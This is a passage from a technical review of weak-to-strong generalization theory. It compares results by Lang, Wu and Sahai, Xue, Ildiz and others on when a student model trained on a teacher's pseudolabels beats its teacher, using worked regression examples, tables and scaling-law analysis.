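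The published version of Lang and colleagues' paper adds a proposition that the expansion condition in their theorem fails if the student can fit the teacher exactly. In that case, the teacher is itself one of the possible students. If the teacher labels an input correctly but a neighbour wrongly, it gives the two inputs different labels, so it is not robust at the correctly labelled one. The inputs where the teacher is both correct and robust therefore have no wrongly labelled neighbours, and the expansion condition fails.

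The proof misses the case where the teacher is right and robust on at most a share q of the correctly labelled inputs. The condition does not apply then. This happens, for example, if all inputs of a class are neighbours. The result also depends on which students count as possible. In their experiments, Lang and colleagues count only those that training can produce from some sample, and Wu and Sahai's student might qualify by that standard.

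Even if the expansion condition holds, the guarantee is weak when the teacher is close to guessing. In the best case, the student is always right and robust everywhere, and c is close to 1. The student then disagrees with the teacher exactly where the teacher is wrong, so D = α and the bound in Theorem 4.1 is α + α(1 − 3/2) = α/2. With a teacher near chance, the bound is about 1/4, even though the student makes no errors.

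The sharper version gives a bound close to 0 for this student, but only if c is extremely close to 1. With a teacher error of 47% and c = 0.9, its bound is 46.6%, barely below the teacher's error. The bound in Theorem 4.1 also includes a penalty for inputs where the student is not robust. The penalty is the fraction of such inputs times 2α/(1 − 2α), which is about 16 at this teacher error, so a fraction of 2% adds 0.31 to the bound. The factor grows without limit as the teacher approaches chance.

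### How a student can overfit and still have a misfit

A student that fits every pseudolabel can still disagree with its teacher on new inputs. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) gives an example that connects this disagreement to the student's gain.

The task is to predict a number y that follows a standard Gaussian distribution. The teacher's main feature is √0.6·y + √0.4·z, where z is standard Gaussian noise unrelated to y. The student's main feature is y itself. Each model also has a huge number of weak features that contain only noise. The errors then follow step by step:

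1. With plenty of clean labels, the teacher learns to multiply its main feature by √0.6, so it predicts 0.6y + 0.49z. It is off by 0.4y − 0.49z, and its squared error is 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40.
2. The student trains on these predictions. Its main feature accounts for 0.6y but not for 0.49z. Its many weak features let it fit the remainder separately on each training input, so its training misfit is close to 0.
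3. On a fresh input, the contributions of the weak features almost cancel out. The student predicts about 0.6y, and its error is 0.4² = 0.16.
4. The student and teacher now differ by 0.49z, so the misfit on fresh inputs is 0.24. This is exactly the student's gain, 0.40 − 0.16.

The student has copied one of the teacher's mistakes, the underestimate of y, and dropped the other. Xue and colleagues show that, in general, the student copies the errors that its prominent features can represent. If the task were only to predict the sign of y, the underestimate would not matter. The teacher would be right 78% of the time and the student almost always.

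Xue and colleagues criticize Lang and colleagues for attributing the correction of mistakes entirely to underfitting, the student's failure to fit wrong pseudolabels during training. This criticism applies more to Lang and colleagues' explanation of their result than to the theorem itself. In the theorem, D is the disagreement on fresh inputs, so a student could fit every training pseudolabel and still meet the theorem's conditions.

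The example is easier than Wu and Sahai's problem in one respect: the student's features do not include the noise z, so the student could not represent its teacher even with unlimited data.

### Do the theories share one idea?

Wu and Sahai suggest that their theory shares a core idea with those of Charikar and colleagues and of Lang and colleagues: learning in stages "purifies representations in the true direction and contracts in false directions".

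This describes Xue and colleagues' example well if it refers to proportions. The true part of the prediction stays at 0.6y while the false part shrinks from 0.49z to almost nothing, so the true part makes up more of the prediction without growing. Wu and Sahai's result also depends only on the ratio of signal to noise.

The description only partly fits the misfit theorem. A linear student removes the errors that its features cannot express, but it keeps the errors that they can express at full size. The description fits Lang and colleagues' theory only as a metaphor, because that theory has no directions in feature space. There, the student corrects the mistakes that conflict with the labels of neighbouring inputs.

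The theories also differ on what happens as the number of pseudolabels grows. Charikar and colleagues' student keeps its advantage even with unlimited pseudolabels, because it still cannot express some of the teacher's mistakes. Lang and colleagues' student keeps its advantage as long as it remains robust and the expansion condition holds. Wu and Sahai, however, expect their student to end up imitating its teacher.

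## High-dimensional regression: what weak labels can improve, and how many to use

In regression with fixed features, theorists can closely approximate the student's error, not just bound it. The calculations show how the error depends on the number of pseudolabels, the teacher's weights and how the student trains. Ildiz and colleagues use them to ask which teacher would be best for a student that gets only n labels.

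### Why the true weights are not always the best ones to teach

Their student has more features than examples and fits its labels by minimum-norm interpolation, without regularization. Such a student underestimates the weights behind its labels. Along a direction with eigenvalue λ, it keeps on average only the share

k = λ ÷ (λ + τ)

where τ takes the value at which the shares of all directions add up to n. A student with 200 labels therefore has the equivalent of 200 full weights to spread over all its features, and the strongest features get the largest shares.

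Losing part of the signal also adds noise to the student's predictions on fresh inputs, because the student still has to fit its labels exactly and uses other features to make up for the missing signal.

A teacher can reduce both problems by departing from the true weights. If it exaggerates a strong feature, the student's shrinkage brings the weight back towards its correct value. The student would lose most of the signal from a weak feature anyway, so the teacher should play that feature down to limit the noise. The ideal teacher multiplies each true weight by

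k ÷ [k² + (1 − k)²Ω/(1 − Ω)], where Ω = Σk²/Σk

It amplifies a feature if k is greater than Ω and damps it if k is smaller. The true weights are already ideal if all eigenvalues are equal, because every k then equals Ω. They are also ideal if the student has more examples than features, because the student then recovers its teacher's weights without shrinkage. Weak labels can therefore beat clean ones only in the overparameterized case.

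### An example with 200 labels

Suppose the i-th eigenvalue is i⁻² and the student has 200 labels and a practically unlimited number of features. Then Ω is about 1/2, and the formulas give these values:

| Feature | Share kept from clean labels | Ideal teacher multiplies the weight by | Share kept from the ideal teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 99% | 1.01 | 100% |
| 50th | 87% | 1.13 | 98% |
| 82nd | 71% | 1.21 | 85% |
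| 127th | 50% | 1.00 | 50% |
| 198th | 29% | 0.50 | 15% |
| 400th | 9% | 0.11 | 1% |

The ideal teacher amplifies about the first 127 features and damps the rest. A simpler teacher, which can only keep a feature at its true weight or drop it, should keep about the first 198. Both cut-offs are proportional to n, the student's number of labels, so a student with fewer labels needs a teacher that relies on fewer features.

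The size of the gain depends on how the signal is spread across features. In an example that Ildiz and colleagues plot, the i-th feature contributes i^(−1.5) to the variance of the correct answer. With unlimited features and no label noise, their formulas imply that the ideal teacher lowers the student's error by 38% compared with clean labels. The simpler teacher lowers it by 36%, so nearly all the gain comes from leaving out signal that the student has too few examples to learn.

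These percentages stay the same as n grows. The student's error falls like n^(−0.5) with either kind of label, so halving it takes four times as many labels. Here, 200 ideal pseudolabels give the same error as about 530 clean labels, and 2,000 give the same error as about 5,300. Ildiz and colleagues prove more generally that when eigenvalues and signal both follow power laws, even the best possible teacher does not change the scaling law.

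### Beating clean labels without beating the teacher

Building the ideal teacher requires already knowing the true weights. The simpler teacher is more realistic, because a small model with only the strongest 198 features would learn the same weights from enough clean data. Ildiz and colleagues call this teacher weak because it has fewer features than its student.

The teacher is still more accurate than its student, whose error equals the teacher's plus a further positive term. In the example above, the teacher's error is 48% of what the student's would be with clean labels, and the student's actual error is 64% of it. The student does better than it would with clean labels but worse than its teacher, so this is not weak-to-strong generalization in the usual sense.

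Ildiz and colleagues got the opposite result in a test on real images. They trained three small convolutional networks, with 28,000 to 127,000 parameters, on the ten-class image dataset CIFAR-10, then finetuned ResNet-50, a much larger pretrained network, on the predictions of each. The students beat all three teachers, but none beat a ResNet-50 finetuned on clean labels. Ildiz and colleagues attribute this to the small networks not selecting features in the way the theory recommends, but they did not try a teacher that does, so this remains a guess. The teachers also labelled the same images they had trained on, which probably made the pseudolabels more accurate than they would be on fresh images.

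### Two ways to overfit a teacher

Wu and Sahai's student and that of Ildiz and colleagues both fit every pseudolabel exactly, but the two theories measure success differently.

Shrinkage matters much more in regression than in classification. If the correct answers are 1 and −1 and a student predicts 0.01 and −0.01, its squared error is 0.98, barely better than predicting zero every time, yet it classifies every example correctly. Wu and Sahai's student can therefore lose almost all of the true signal and still classify well, as long as the noise in its predictions is smaller than the signal that remains.

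The theories also consider different limits. In Ildiz and colleagues' main theorem, the ratio of features to examples stays fixed, say at 2.5, and the error approaches a value they can calculate. In Wu and Sahai's model, this ratio grows without bound as the problem gets larger; it is 250 in the earlier example with 400,000 pseudolabels. This is why, in the limit, their student is either perfectly accurate or no better than chance.

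Both papers conclude that weak labels can beat the same number of clean ones, but for unrelated reasons. In Ildiz and colleagues' regression problem, a good teacher's labels leave out what the student could not learn. In Wu and Sahai's multilabel argument, weak labels carry more information per example.

### Can weak labels improve a scaling law?

In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026), Diyuan Wu (not the Wu of Wu and Sahai), Chen and colleagues find that a student's error can fall faster than its teacher's, and can fall even when the teacher's does not. This seems to contradict Ildiz and colleagues.

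Their setting differs in three ways. The features are random, like the outputs of a neural network whose first layer keeps its random initial weights. Both models use ridge regularization, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, so they no longer fit their labels exactly. Finally, the student is compared with its teacher rather than with a student trained on clean labels.

For example, let n be the number of clean labels, which contain some noise, and suppose both models have plenty of features. Each model in effect learns roughly the n^z strongest directions, and a stronger penalty lowers z. Learning too few directions misses part of the signal, while learning too many fits the noise. If the eigenvalues fall like i⁻² and the squared coefficients of the target like i⁻³, the missed signal adds an error of about n^(−2z) and the noise adds about n^(−(1−z)). The best choice is z = 1/3,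 where both terms equal n^(−2/3).

A teacher with almost no penalty has z = 1 and fits so much noise that more labels don't reduce its error. A student with a suitable penalty and at least n pseudolabels can still reach z = 1/3 and an error of about n^(−2/3), so a thousand times more data would reduce its error a hundredfold.

But the teacher could have reached the same rate by using the right penalty on its own clean labels. Wu and colleagues show that no student can improve the scaling law of an optimally tuned teacher. This fits Ildiz and colleagues' result. The student can undo a teacher's bad tuning but does no better than the rate that clean labels already allow.

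An improved scaling law also requires the student to learn fewer directions than its teacher (a smaller z), which is an unusual meaning of "strong". Even when the teacher's main problem is having too few random features, the student needs more features but must still learn fewer directions. In simulations with 20,000-dimensional data, a well-tuned student improved steadily while its teacher did not. The scaling laws describe an explicit approximation to the student's error, which Wu and colleagues have proved accurate enough in only some of the cases they consider.

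In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) find a similar limit for the error itself. In their model, all features have the same variance, and the teacher's best penalty equals the noise variance times the number of features per example. If the teacher's penalty is at least this strong, no student with an ordinary ridge penalty can beat the teacher. If it is weaker, the student may beat the teacher by adding its own penalty. An overparameterized student can do so only if its penalty falls within a certain range, and sometimes no such range exists.

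The student can beat even an optimally tuned teacher if the student's penalty suits the task better than the teacher's, for example because it falls mainly on irrelevant features. Moniri and Hassani suggest that better pretraining could provide this advantage. Wu and Sahai's student has a comparable advantage because its features are better.

### How many pseudolabels help

The theories differ most clearly in what they predict as the number of pseudolabels grows. When teacher and student share the same features, a student with at least as many pseudolabels as features copies its teacher exactly. Zeinalpour and Najafi show that having too few pseudolabels can also be a problem, because the student may then lose more signal than noise.

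They simulated a teacher with 400 features and 200 noisy clean labels. The eigenvalues fell like i^(−α):

| Decay α | Noise variance | Pseudolabels with which the student beats its teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.5 | about 18 to 399 |
| 1.8 | 2 | 1 to 399 |
| 2.2 | 0.5 | about 39 to 399 |
| 2.2 | 2 | 1 or 2, and about 30 to 399 |

The useful range can therefore extend beyond a narrow band in the middle. For α up to 2, Zeinalpour and Najafi find a gain at every fixed ratio of pseudolabels to features below 1, if the problem is large enough. For somewhat larger α, the ratio must also exceed a critical value. In every case, the gain shrinks to zero as the ratio approaches 1.

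Wu and Sahai's student needs far more pseudolabels than its teacher had clean labels, whereas the student in high-dimensional regression can gain from 18 pseudolabels when its teacher had 200 clean labels. But it also achieves much less. For α = 1.8, the formulas imply that it removes about a fifth of the teacher's error when pseudolabels are plentiful but still far fewer than features. This gain is compatible with Wu and Sahai's remark about bootstrapping because the remark concerned accuracy, while the gain is in squared error. Squared error can fall without any prediction changing sign, which would leave a classifier's accuracy unchanged.

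More pseudolabels can become useful again if the student's features limit what it can copy. Zeinalpour and Najafi also study teachers and students with different random features. In one of their settings, the input has 400 coordinates, of which 20 carry the signal. The teacher has 16 random features and the student has 320. Their formulas then give the following pattern:

- **Up to about 45 pseudolabels:** the student is worse than its teacher.
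- **About 45 to 143:** the student is better.
- **About 143 to 649:** the student is worse again. Its error peaks near 320, where it has just enough features to fit its labels and does so with very large weights.
- **Above about 649:** the student is better, however many pseudolabels it gets.

In the lower successful range, the student has too few pseudolabels to copy its teacher, as in Wu and Sahai's model. In the upper range, it has too few features to express all of its teacher's mistakes, as in Charikar and colleagues' misfit theorem. Both effects can occur in the same model, with a range between them where neither protects the student. Someone who stopped testing at 500 pseudolabels would wrongly conclude that adding more could not restore the student's advantage.

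### Stopping before the student copies

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies a student with unlimited pseudolabels and features, in a setting that Medvedev and colleagues introduced in 2025. The student reproduces its teacher if it trains to the end, but it can avoid this by stopping early. Gradient descent learns the strongest directions first, so the student can learn the signal before it fits most of the teacher's mistakes.

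On a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1, the student's error can fall to about the square of the teacher's, so a teacher error of 0.1 could lead to a student error of around 0.01, ignoring constants. Medvedev and colleagues proved that no stopping time can do better than the square. Oliveira and Paquette show that a student can achieve this when the target has a single level of complexity, although their result for standard ReLU networks assumes that the random features behave like Gaussian ones. The improvement can be smaller for a mixed target, because its simple and complex parts may need different stopping times. The best stopping time also depends on the target's complexity and the teacher's error, which are hard to know without clean labels.

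### Evidence from language models

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), by Busbridge and colleagues, offers evidence from larger models. The study fits a formula to the losses of language models trained on the outputs of other language models. In simplified form, it is

student loss = teacher loss + C × (A/N^a + B/D^b)^g

Here N is the student's size, D is the amount of training text, C is a positive factor that depends partly on the teacher's loss, and the other letters are fitted constants. As N and D grow, the student's loss approaches the teacher's, as the theories of copying predict.

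Zeinalpour and Najafi cite the study as evidence that the student's advantage rises and then falls. They report that, beyond some point, more teacher-labelled examples made students overfit to their teachers and erased the advantage, even when the student was much larger. The formula alone cannot confirm this, because its second term is never negative. It therefore cannot describe a student that beats its teacher, and in it more text always lowers the student's loss towards the teacher's. The formula supports the prediction that students end up copying their teachers, but it does not show how many pseudolabels a student should get before then.
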